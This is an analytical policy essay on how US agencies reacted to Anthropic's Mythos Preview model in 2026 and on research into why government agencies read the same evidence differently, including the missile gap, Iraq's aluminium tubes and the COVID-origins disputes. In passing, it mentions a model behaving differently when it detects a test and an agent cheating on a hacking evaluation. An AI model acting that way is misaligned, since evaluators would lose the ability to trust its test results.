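The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before Mythos Preview appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a court opinion. In January, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, but the company refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and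 on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon's argument was about control. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that officials feared the company might "pull the plug" because of its ideological views. Anthropic denies it would do this. The designation came about a month before the Mythos announcement, so it was not a response to the model's hacking ability. When that warning sign arrived, the Pentagon's leaders already saw Anthropic as an unreliable supplier.

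Treasury changed course quickly. On 2 March, Bessent announced that the department was ending its use of Anthropic's products. On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that regulators class all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system. None of Anthropic's published examples was an attack on a bank. The closest was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

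Within two weeks Treasury was negotiating for access to the model. Its secretary and the president were the same as in March, so new evidence is the most likely reason for the change. The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with major banks in the same week, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. The Pentagon's contract dispute gave neither central bank a reason to worry about Anthropic, so their reaction suggests that financial regulators in different countries interpreted this warning sign similarly.

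Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of the sources said that other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, though most other organizations with access were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

Given CISA's mission, one would expect it to be among the first agencies to get the model, since banks and power companies look to it for advice on what to fix. Yet Axios reported on 21 April that CISA had no access, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. It is unclear whether the staff losses and proposed cut slowed its efforts to get the model. CISA got full access only in June,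 and an official told Defense One that the National Cyber Director's office had still not set clear parameters for using it.

CISA's case shows that an agency's mission can help predict what its staff would want to do with a model, but not whether they will get it. CISA's access depended on Anthropic's choice of recipients and on negotiations with the White House. The arrangement was simpler in Britain, where the NSA's counterparts said they had access through the country's AI Security Institute.

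### Why the NSA differed from its own department

An official's department is not enough to predict how they will treat a model. While Pentagon leaders were arguing that Anthropic's products endangered national security, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the newest of them.

Wilson's approach offers one answer because it starts with operators' work. People who search software for flaws can use Mythos directly, whatever contract officials think of its maker. Cyber Command, also inside the Pentagon, took a similar view. Novotny told Sabin that the command was building systems that could switch between models from any company or country, even China, with "no politics". Such systems would also ease Hegseth's worry about suppliers, since a unit that can change models quickly loses less if one company withdraws. But Cyber Command and the NSA have shared a commander, so they are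 not fully independent examples.

Hegseth was asking whether the military could rely on Anthropic, while the NSA was probably asking what Mythos could do. An NSA analyst could agree that the company might withdraw the model and still want to use it, because losing a tool halfway through a search for software flaws is an inconvenience, not the disaster it could be in the middle of a battle. The split is therefore weak evidence that the NSA and its parent department disagreed about how dangerous Mythos was, and better evidence that an agency's mission affects which facts its officials care about.

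The rules left some room for both positions. The 180-day deadline ran until early September, though a grace period for removing old products does not really explain starting to use a new one. NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts, issued in June, allowed waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. Senior officials may also have known about the NSA's use in April and tolerated it because they saw the designation mainly as leverage over Anthropic. If so, bargaining would account for some of what happened, and mission would explain less of it.

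### Personal and party politics

Politics is a serious rival explanation for the episode. The president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, and the Pentagon's lawyers complained about the company's ideology. In April, the administration removed CAISI's new head over past work with Anthropic. Just Security described a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons.

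Court rulings have been mixed. Anthropic sued over two designations made under different laws, alleging illegal retaliation. The government defended its action as lawful and based on national security, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March, and a federal court there blocked one of the designations in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

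The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude created a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. Both judges in the majority were Trump appointees. At a hearing in May, they had questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Given those doubts, their ruling provides little evidence about Hegseth's motives.

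On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quoted Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

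The early rulings also explain some of the difference between agencies. MeriTalk reported that from April, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued. Treasury could therefore negotiate when the Pentagon could not, whatever their missions. The rulings do not explain the NSA's response, because the NSA was under the same restriction as the rest of the Pentagon.

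Officials at several agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of the order to cut ties with the company. Party politics alone doesn't explain this, because it would have led all agencies under the same president to keep away. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security.

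Mission probably explains why Pentagon leaders cared so much about a supplier's restrictions. Hegseth's January instruction covered AI contracts in general, and NSPM-11 later applied the same concern to every commercial supplier. Politics better explains the severity of the response, since the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract without declaring the company a security risk. It would be a good test if a second major developer, on better terms with the administration, refused the same uses. Google could have been that developer in April, when more than 560 employees urged its chief executive to keep its AI out of classified military work, but the company reportedly signed a deal with the Pentagon instead.

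## How far an official's position predicts their judgement

The Mythos episode involved only a few agencies, and missions, party politics and court orders all influenced them at once, so it cannot show how strongly a person's job shapes what they see in evidence. Researchers have studied this more directly among company managers, presidents' advisers and American admirals. Their results suggest that an official's job predicts fairly well what they talk about, but predicts poorly what they recommend.

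### Managers reading the same business case

In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 middle managers a long description of a steel company and asked each which problem a new president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a later account of the experiment, 83 per cent of the sales executives chose sales, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The managers had no stake in the steel company, so the sales executives who chose sales were more likely reporting what they had noticed than defending a budget.

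The sample was small, though. Only six of the 23 managers worked in sales, so 83 per cent means five people, and 29 per cent of the other 17 is also five. If those ten answers had been distributed at random among the managers, five or more would have come from sales about 3 per cent of the time. If just one of the five in sales had named a different problem, that probability would have been 13 per cent, and chance would have been a reasonable explanation.

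James Walsh revisited the question in *Selectivity and Selective Perception* (1988). He recorded managers' whole work histories and their beliefs, then measured in three ways how they handled information in a decision with no clear structure. Walsh concluded that the managers were not the "simple-minded information processors" that other researchers had come to expect.

In *The selective perception of managers revisited* (1997), Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated both studies and traced much of the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to name more. Dearborn and Simon had asked only for the most urgent problem, so a manager who saw five problems and put sales first looked the same as one who saw only sales. An agency reviewing an AI test could have the same problem if its form has room for only one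 main concern.

Beyer and colleagues did find some links between experience and perception, but most were negative. People with experience in an area seem more often to have noticed less of something than to have noticed more. This resembles Eden's account of nuclear planning, in which the experts on blast left out fire.

Executives at work may also behave differently from managers reading a case. In a field study, *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that executives' past area of work did not affect which changes they noticed in their organizations' surroundings.

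### What presidents heard in Cold War crises

Unlike the managers, officials advise a leader who can promote or dismiss them, which gives them reasons to slant their advice. In *Informing the Leader* (2022), the political scientist Robert Schub examined what American officials told presidents from Eisenhower to Carter on 61 occasions when the president was considering force. The records contained 5,404 statements by 176 people, all from memos to the president or meetings he attended.

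Schub first sorted 475 passages by hand into military and political types. Military passages covered subjects such as the size and location of an adversary's forces. Political passages covered a foreign leader's support at home, an adversary's willingness to keep fighting, or what would follow a victory. He then used the sorted passages to train a computer program, which scored the rest of the records based on the words associated with each type. In tests, the program's results matched the hand sorting 88 per cent of the time.

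State Department officials talked about politics more than officials from other agencies did. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the Pentagon's advice scored 0.35 on a scale from 0 (military) to 1 (political), while the State Department's scored 0.89. Pentagon officials compared airstrikes with mining North Korea's harbours, while State Department officials discussed how the Soviet Union would react. Across all the crises, the data were 116 times as probable under a statistical model that included the State Department's role as under one that ignored it.

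Diplomats also sounded less sure. Words like "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6 per cent of what they said, compared with 5.0 per cent for officials from other agencies. The evidence for this difference is much weaker, with a ratio of 2.6 compared with 116. Schub's main explanation is that politics is harder to observe than tanks and aircraft, so people who discuss it have more to be unsure about.

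Schub then tested a version of Miles's law, which predicts that civilians at the Pentagon will favour more aggressive policies than diplomats do. The civilians did so in 30 per cent of cases, but the diplomats were more aggressive in 25 per cent, and the two groups recommended similar policies in the rest. Individuals also changed sides. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, while Rogers consented. The test covered at most 61 cases, so it could have missed a small tendency, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

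A defender of Miles's law could reply that the State Department's interest is not always peace. Scholars have explained Hillary Clinton's hawkish positions as Secretary of State by pointing to competing interests inside the department. Schub objected that if an analyst works out a department's interests only after hearing its advice, no advice could count against the theory. That seems right, but a scale from dovish to hawkish is a crude measure of what agencies want. Officials from two agencies can each recommend their own agency's tools, such as export controls or classified testing, without either being obviously more hawkish.

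Schub's records are also limited to what advisers said, which may differ from what they noticed. Presidents expect diplomats to talk about politics and can discourage them from raising other subjects. President Obama reportedly criticized Secretary of State John Kerry for bringing him military plans for Syria. A diplomat in that position may understand the military evidence well but not mention it.

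### Personal views and the rules for giving advice

If an official's department doesn't explain how hawkish they are, their personal outlook may predict their judgement better. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 Cold War officials was. They also collected records of 2,685 discussions between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988 (a count from their 2023 draft). Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the discussion. This held even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views. To predict what an agency's head will say about a dangerous model, an analyst should therefore look at that person's record as well as their job.

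Tyler Jost has also studied whether leaders benefit from what their agencies know, using data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He divided governments into three types:

- **Integrated:** agencies can reach the leader and check one another's information.
- **Siloed:** agencies can reach the leader but cannot check one another.
- **Fragmented:** the leader makes decisions largely without the agencies.

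Governments of the integrated type were less likely to start international crises in which they failed to get what they wanted.

In 1961, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, set up military outposts on land that China also claimed. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold them, but Nehru thought China was unlikely to retaliate. India lost the war that followed in 1962. The advisers' jobs had given them relevant knowledge, but it did not change the government's decision.

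Leaders choose these arrangements themselves, so Jost's comparison is not an experiment. Leaders who fear their own officials tend to keep them at a distance, and may also make mistakes for other reasons. If Jost is right, though, differences between agencies can improve a government's judgement, as long as officials see one another's evidence and can challenge it in front of the leader.

### Admirals and the Navy's budget

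Budgets should be an easier test for Miles's law than crises, since Allison himself thought an official's job predicted their position most reliably on budget questions. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, looked at the US Navy, whose officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, comes from one of these communities and strongly influences what the Navy buys. If background matters, aviators in that job should buy more aircraft, and submariners more submarines.

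Rhodes tested whether the background of the officer in charge of the Navy affected the share of its procurement budget spent on aircraft from 1956 to 1988, allowing for wars and gradual change over time. Background had no significant effect. The only clear pattern was a slow decline in the aircraft share, whoever was in charge. Rhodes also checked the tonnage of new ships and the make-up of the fleet, and again found no support for the theory. If anything, the Navy seemed to build fewer submarines when a submariner was in charge.

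Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became Chief of Naval Operations in 1970, spent about the same share of the Navy's procurement budget on aircraft as his three predecessors. The share was 34.5 per cent under Zumwalt and 35.5 per cent under them, a difference well within normal variation. Under his immediate predecessor, an aviator, it was only 31.6 per cent. Zumwalt claimed to have corrected his predecessors' excessive spending on aviation, and he may have believed that his background shaped the fleet, but the budget figures don't support this.

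The submarine result is hard to interpret because no submariner held the Navy's top job between 1947 and 1982, and for much of that time Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactors, was promoting submarines from another office. Rhodes also measured the Navy's purchases rather than its leaders' views, and an aviator could have wanted more aircraft but failed to get them.

Rhodes thought that ideas explained the Navy's choices better than interests did, especially the image of sea warfare that officers inherited from the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan. This fits quite well with Eden's concept of an organizational frame. If aviators, submariners and surface sailors share one picture of what a navy is for, replacing one with another will change little. Rhodes's results therefore count against rivalry inside an agency as an explanation, but they do not show that the Navy sees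 the world as the State Department does.

### When presidents pay less attention

Most of the evidence against Miles's law comes from crises, when presidents are watching closely. Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, studied a conflict where they had good reason to expect bureaucratic politics, because the armed services were fighting over their budgets after the Cold War. They found that bureaucratic politics mattered less in crises, and that it best explained how mid-ranking career officials behaved and how officials drew up options. Presidents had more control over the agenda and the final choice.

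In *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, Malis and Thrall (2025) proposed a reason for such differences. Officials' own preferences should affect policy more when domestic politics leaves a leader little time to supervise them. A Cold War president discussing an air strike had good reason to supervise closely, but no president will read most AI test results. Mid-level staff will probably decide which results to pass on and which responses to propose, so an agency's outlook may matter more at that stage than Schub's results imply.

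### Who joins and what the job does to them

Even a clear difference between two agencies doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be selection, where people who already think a certain way join the agency or get hired by it, or socialization, where training, colleagues and daily work change how officials think. If it is selection, a government could broaden an agency's outlook by recruiting different people, but with socialization the new recruits may soon think like everyone else.

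The best evidence close to AI comes from Cyber Command. In *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion*, Demarest, Jost and Schub (2024) ran a survey experiment asking its staff how useful different weapons were for coercion, or forcing an opponent to give in. Staff rated cyber and conventional weapons about equally. They were more optimistic about both than members of the public who took the same survey.

The researchers attributed this optimism to organizational culture rather than to expertise or self-interest. The pattern fits that explanation, because self-interest would have given Cyber Command's staff a reason to rate cyber weapons above conventional ones. But a comparison with the public can't show how Cyber Command differs from other agencies, such as CISA. People who already believe in coercion may also be more likely to join a military command.

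Surveys of young Americans support at least some role for selection. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) examined why military personnel are more patriotic and conservative than civilians on average. It found that young men entering the armed forces already differed slightly from their peers before the services had much chance to change them.

Schub's data suggest that the work itself is a third influence. Diplomats used 0.6 more uncertain words per hundred than other advisers overall, but only about 0.05 more when the subject was purely military. If the difference arose because cautious people chose to become diplomats, it should have been about as large on military subjects. Most of the diplomats' caution seems to have come from the subjects they handled and from knowing the gaps in the evidence. A specialist in AI evaluations might similarly sound unsure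 about an agent's score on a hacking test because they know how it could have cheated.

Transfers between jobs would separate these influences better, because the person stays the same while the position changes. The famous example, Miles's budget examiner, is an anecdote about one man. In *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) reviewed the newer research and noted that some groups of officials remain understudied. Government testers of AI models are probably among them, since their institutes are only a few years old.

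### What this means for evidence about AI

None of these studies measured how officials from different agencies judge the same evidence about a dangerous AI model. Applying their findings to AI means assuming that what held for diplomats and admirals also holds for people reading model evaluations. That is plausible for what officials pay attention to, since NSA and Commerce staff do different work and learn different things. The research gives much less reason to expect the two agencies to disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

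Policy exercises could help test how far an official's position shapes their judgement. RAND, a research institute, has run "Day After" games about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players in exercises like these can represent different agencies. Assigning the roles at random prevents players' existing views from influencing which agency they represent. If players representing the NSA then ask for secrecy more often than players representing Commerce, the role itself is the likely cause.

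However, a player in a game usually has little more than a briefing sheet to define their role. Someone playing an NSA official may be acting out their own stereotype of the agency, and the game would then measure that stereotype. Players haven't spent years earning promotions for breaking codes, and they don't risk their jobs by giving unwelcome advice. They also influence one another, so a game with 20 people is closer to one observation than to 20. Inviting real officials to represent their own agencies makes the game more realistic but reintroduces the problem of selection.

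Games can still be useful for thinking through a policy. Before the United States escalated the Vietnam War, several rounds of war games predicted that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. But these results give little evidence about whether the players' jobs shaped their views.

A better experiment would give officials from several agencies the same test report and ask each of them privately how dangerous the model is and what the government should do. Asking the two questions separately would show whether the agencies disagree about the evidence or only about the response. The researchers could then ask the same people again after some of them had changed jobs. The plan for three officials from Commerce's AI testing centre to answer to the White House would create a small natural experiment of this kind. If they begin to read similar results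 differently, their new position may be the reason, although three people would be an even smaller sample than Dearborn and Simon's.

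## Why agencies disagree about the same evidence

American intelligence estimates sometimes show how two agencies judged the same facts, because an agency that rejects a joint conclusion can put its dissent in writing. Surveys and crisis records rarely allow this comparison. Researchers can use dissents over Soviet missiles, Iraqi aluminium tubes and the origin of COVID-19 to examine what the agencies disagreed about.

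### Information, beliefs and costs

Officials at two agencies may disagree because they have different information. They may also have the same information but different prior beliefs about how probable the danger was. Or they may agree on the probability and still want different responses, because a mistake would have different consequences for each agency.

A simple rule shows how costs matter. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed alarm. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because it is a mistake only if there is no danger. Waiting costs *pM* on average. Acting is therefore better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

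*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a bank regulator and a trade agency both put the probability that criminals could use a new AI model to empty bank accounts at 0.2. (The numbers here and in the next example are illustrative.) The regulator rates the harm of a false alarm at 1 and of a missed alarm at 9, so it acts when the probability is above 1/(1+9), or 0.1. The trade agency, which worries about exporters, rates the harm of a false alarm at 3 and of a missed alarm at 2. Its threshold is 3/(3+2), or 0.6, so it waits, even though it agrees with the regulator about the model.

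The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a response would prevent only half of it, *M* should be half as large, and the regulator's threshold rises to about 0.18.

Suppose instead that both agencies consider a false alarm as bad as a missed danger, so each acts when it puts the probability of danger above 0.5, but they start with different beliefs. A test gives a result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each agency multiplies its odds of danger by five. An agency that started at 0.02 had odds of 1 to 49, which become 5 to 49, a probability of about 0.09. An agency that started at 0.2 had odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or about 0.56. The second agency acts and the first waits, though both reasoned correctly. After three independent results of the same strength, the first agency would reach about 0.72 and act too.

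Officials can also disagree about how strong a result is because they hold different beliefs about the test, rather than about the danger. A specialist who knows that harmless models often produce the same score will multiply the odds by much less than five.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether agencies disagree about how likely the danger is or about how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An official who dreads missing a real warning may overstate the probability of danger, which makes a disagreement about harm look like one about probability.

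### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik two months later. In August 1958, American agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs some time in 1960, and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Time's *DEFENSE* reported that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy forecast a Soviet lead in operational ICBMs in the early 1960s, perhaps by 3 to 1.

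Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in an interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the agencies mostly agreed at first. They had picked round numbers like 100 and 500 and estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviet Union could reach them. The agencies split around the end of 1959, after more information and analysis. The Air Force's projection was the highest, the Army and Navy's the lowest, and the CIA's in between.

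Unequal information does not seem to explain much of this disagreement. In February 1960, officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force and staff from the CIA and NSA began reviewing the Air Force's evidence together. By April the group had concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, but the agencies' projections still differed that summer.

Differences in belief explain more of the disagreement. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the lack of missiles in the photographs was weak evidence that there were none elsewhere. An analyst who expected a crash programme could suppose that the missiles were in Siberia, while one who expected a slow programme could conclude that there were none. Day reports in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but that definitive proof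 that Siberia was not full of ICBMs came only in late 1961.

The Army and Navy came closest to the real count. According to Military Wiki, even the CIA's figures were far too high, so the Air Force was not the only agency that was wrong.

The services' own interests probably mattered too. The Air Force operated America's bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force would have threatened its bases but strengthened its case for more money. An account on Weapons and Warfare accuses the services of exploiting the scare to increase the Pentagon's budget, and names the Air Force's intelligence chief, James Walsh, as the worst offender. In November 1959 Walsh forecast 50 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1960, though he may have believed it. The budget explanation fits the Navy less well, because the Navy was developing missiles for submarines and a frightening Soviet lead would have helped to justify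 them.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". An earlier CIA *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) accepted that the estimates contributed to the crisis but blamed it on the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights. The agency was judging its own work, though the incomplete photographs support its verdict. Overall, the dispute seems to have been about beliefs, with the Air Force's interests pushing it toward the same view.

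### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy. Iraq might use them to make rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs, or bodies for artillery rockets. Until then, according to PeaceLink's *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, the agencies had agreed that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but had not restarted its programme.

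CIA analysts decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The blog Musings on Iraq (2018) counted ten CIA assessments between June 2001 and July 2002, all reaching that conclusion. Specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were for rockets. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* gives their main reasons:

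- The dimensions and alloy were identical to those of tubes that Iraq had bought for rockets in the 1980s.
- Iraq had already built and tested much better centrifuges than these tubes would allow.
- A centrifuge programme would also need hundreds of thousands of other special parts, and nobody had seen Iraq trying to buy them.

In the joint estimate of October 2002, most agencies took the CIA's view of the tubes, but the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. The bureau also rejected the wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, calling the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" in a passage the Carnegie Endowment quoted alongside the majority's text. The Energy Department dissented only about the tubes and accepted the wider claim on other grounds.

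Part of the problem was that facts known to Energy had too little influence, because its analysts were largely outside the process. For example, the estimate treated the high price of the tubes as a sign of their importance to Iraq, but Brookings reported that when Energy asked an American manufacturer for a quote, the price was higher than Iraq's.

Both sides knew the size of the tubes and what they were made of, but disagreed about what this showed. CIA analysts stressed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and all the agencies accepted that they could after modification. But the same would be true of a good rocket tube, so this was weak evidence of Iraq's purpose. The exact match with Iraq's old rocket tubes was much stronger evidence that the new ones were also for rockets, because the match would be an odd coincidence if Iraq were buying them for centrifuges.

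The CIA also had expert support. According to a book passage quoted by National Review, a "red team" from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including people who had built centrifuges, judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Oak Ridge belongs to the Energy Department, so the disagreement was not simply between departments. However, the CIA had assembled the team.

The dissent may have had so little effect because officials feared missing a threat much more than acting on a false alarm. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting help to build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were certain. That threshold implies that missing a real threat is 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. An official who held it would hardly care whether the CIA or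 Energy was right about the tubes, because even Energy's view left some chance of a bomb.

National Journal (2006) reported that President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the dissents by Energy and State. Officials had at first spoken publicly as if nobody disagreed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003).

Energy and the State Department's bureau were right. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the information available before the war had pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. Inspectors found no active nuclear programme after the invasion. The false alarm also did serious harm, because it had helped to justify a war.

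### The origin of COVID-19

In 2021 President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review how the pandemic began. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published the results in *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*. Every agency thought an infected animal and a laboratory incident were both plausible sources, but they disagreed about which was more likely. The table gives their last known positions. It includes the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts that prepares joint estimates.

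| Body | Favoured origin | Stated confidence | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate | None known |
| Energy Department | Laboratory | Low | Moved to this view by early 2023 |
| CIA | Laboratory | Low | Undecided in 2023; moved by January 2025 |
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Animal | Low in 2021 | Still favoured an animal origin in January 2025 |
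| One unnamed agency | Undecided in 2023 | None | None known |

Confidence here describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. An agency can think a laboratory origin is much more likely than not and still have low confidence in that conclusion because its sources are fragmentary.

ODNI attributed the split largely to how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. In June 2021, analysts from across the agencies spent two days checking the intelligence reports against each hypothesis. They found that most of the reports fitted both hypotheses, and they did not believe the rest. A report that is equally likely under either hypothesis gives analysts no reason to change their view of which is right.

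The analysts did start in different places. Those who favoured an animal origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and traders handle wild animals than laboratory workers do. Those who favoured a laboratory origin stressed that the first known cases were in Wuhan, where the Institute of Virology did risky work on coronaviruses, sometimes with poor precautions. Both approaches are reasonable, but the first compares COVID-19 with past epidemics and the second compares it with other outbreaks near laboratories.

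The Department of Energy and the FBI both favoured a laboratory incident as the origin of COVID-19, but "for different reasons" (ODNI, 2023).

New information has played a smaller part. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a council memo of 17 January 2025, which mentions two agencies, their names redacted by ODNI, that changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting. AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025) reports that the CIA's shift to favouring a laboratory origin did not result from new intelligence. The shift followed a review requested by the Biden administration, and the memo already recorded it three days before Donald Trump returned to office. Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, chose to publish the new judgement but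 therefore probably did not cause it.

Politics may still have affected the official positions. In May 2026 a CIA officer, James Erdman, testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Its chairman, Rand Paul, accused officials of a cover-up and said the CIA's scientists had repeatedly judged a laboratory leak the most likely origin of COVID-19. NTD's *CIA Analysts Believed COVID-19 Came From Lab, Leaders Buried Assessments* reported that the CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater" while repeating that a leak was most likely. If Paul is right, the CIA's undecided position in 2021 reflected its leaders' preferences more than its analysts' reading of the evidence.

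The following month, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which presents a laboratory leak as fact. The agencies remained divided, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*. The argument over secrecy also continues. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that a retired officer disputes ODNI's claim that it cannot release more.

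Nobody knows which agencies are right about where COVID-19 came from, because no one has proved either origin. Scientists have not found a virus close enough to be the direct ancestor of the one that causes the disease.

### What would settle a disagreement

Agencies that disagree because they have different information can share it. Sharing the Energy Department's price quote could have quickly refuted one bad argument about the tubes. Sharing test reports could also settle some disagreements about AI models between the NSA and Commerce's testing centre.

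Argument may help when the disagreement is about beliefs, especially if each side says in advance what would change its mind, but it doesn't always work. The agencies held a formal debate about the origin of COVID-19 in 2021 and were still divided afterward. ODNI judged that they would need new facts to agree, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had the virus before the outbreak. The dispute over the missile gap also ended because satellites provided new evidence, not because one service persuaded another.

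Neither data nor argument will settle a disagreement about how much different losses matter. The bank regulator and the trade agency could share every file, agree on a probability of 0.2, and still want different things. In a democracy, elected leaders should decide how much a bank customer's loss matters compared with an exporter's. They can do this only if officials report the probability separately from the recommendation, because an agency that sends the president only "delay the release" has already made that decision for them.

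### Why reforms cannot abolish warning failure

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that governments will always suffer some intelligence failures, however they organize their agencies. He thought major failures of warning came mainly from leaders' psychology and less from analysts missing the relevant data, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual reforms either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones.

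Worst-case analysis, one of those reforms, amounts to lowering the threshold for action. Under the threshold rule, the same evidence then leads to fewer missed threats but more false alarms, and people stop listening after enough false alarms. In spring 1973, Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egyptian forces gathered again in October, Israel put off a full mobilization until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

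Betts had similar doubts about appointing a devil's advocate, an official whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Colleagues can easily discount someone who has to disagree. Having several agencies argue their cases in front of a leader brings out more evidence, but it also lets the leader pick the agency that shares the leader's view.

The tubes case fits Betts's argument well, because the dissent reached the president and changed nothing. The missile gap fits less well, because satellites gave analysts better evidence. Better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed alarms, while changing the threshold for raising an alarm reduces one but increases the other. Betts's claim that failure is inevitable still allows for such improvements. There is some reason to hope for similar progress with AI, because testers can run the same experiment on a model many times, which nobody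 could do with the Soviet missile programme. That advantage would shrink if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

In *Warning Intelligence*, the American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo observed that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, because officials can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. If an official delays a dangerous AI model, people can see the company's lost sales but not the attack that the delay prevented. Officials who expect blame for the lost sales and no credit for preventing the attack will wait longer to act than the country's interests justify.

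## Standard procedures and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Officials who decide that a danger is real still need a way to act on it. The organizational process model predicts that they will use an existing procedure, even if it suits the problem badly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market worldwide with a letter about exports. This case supports the prediction only in part, because officials had to extend the procedure far beyond its usual use.

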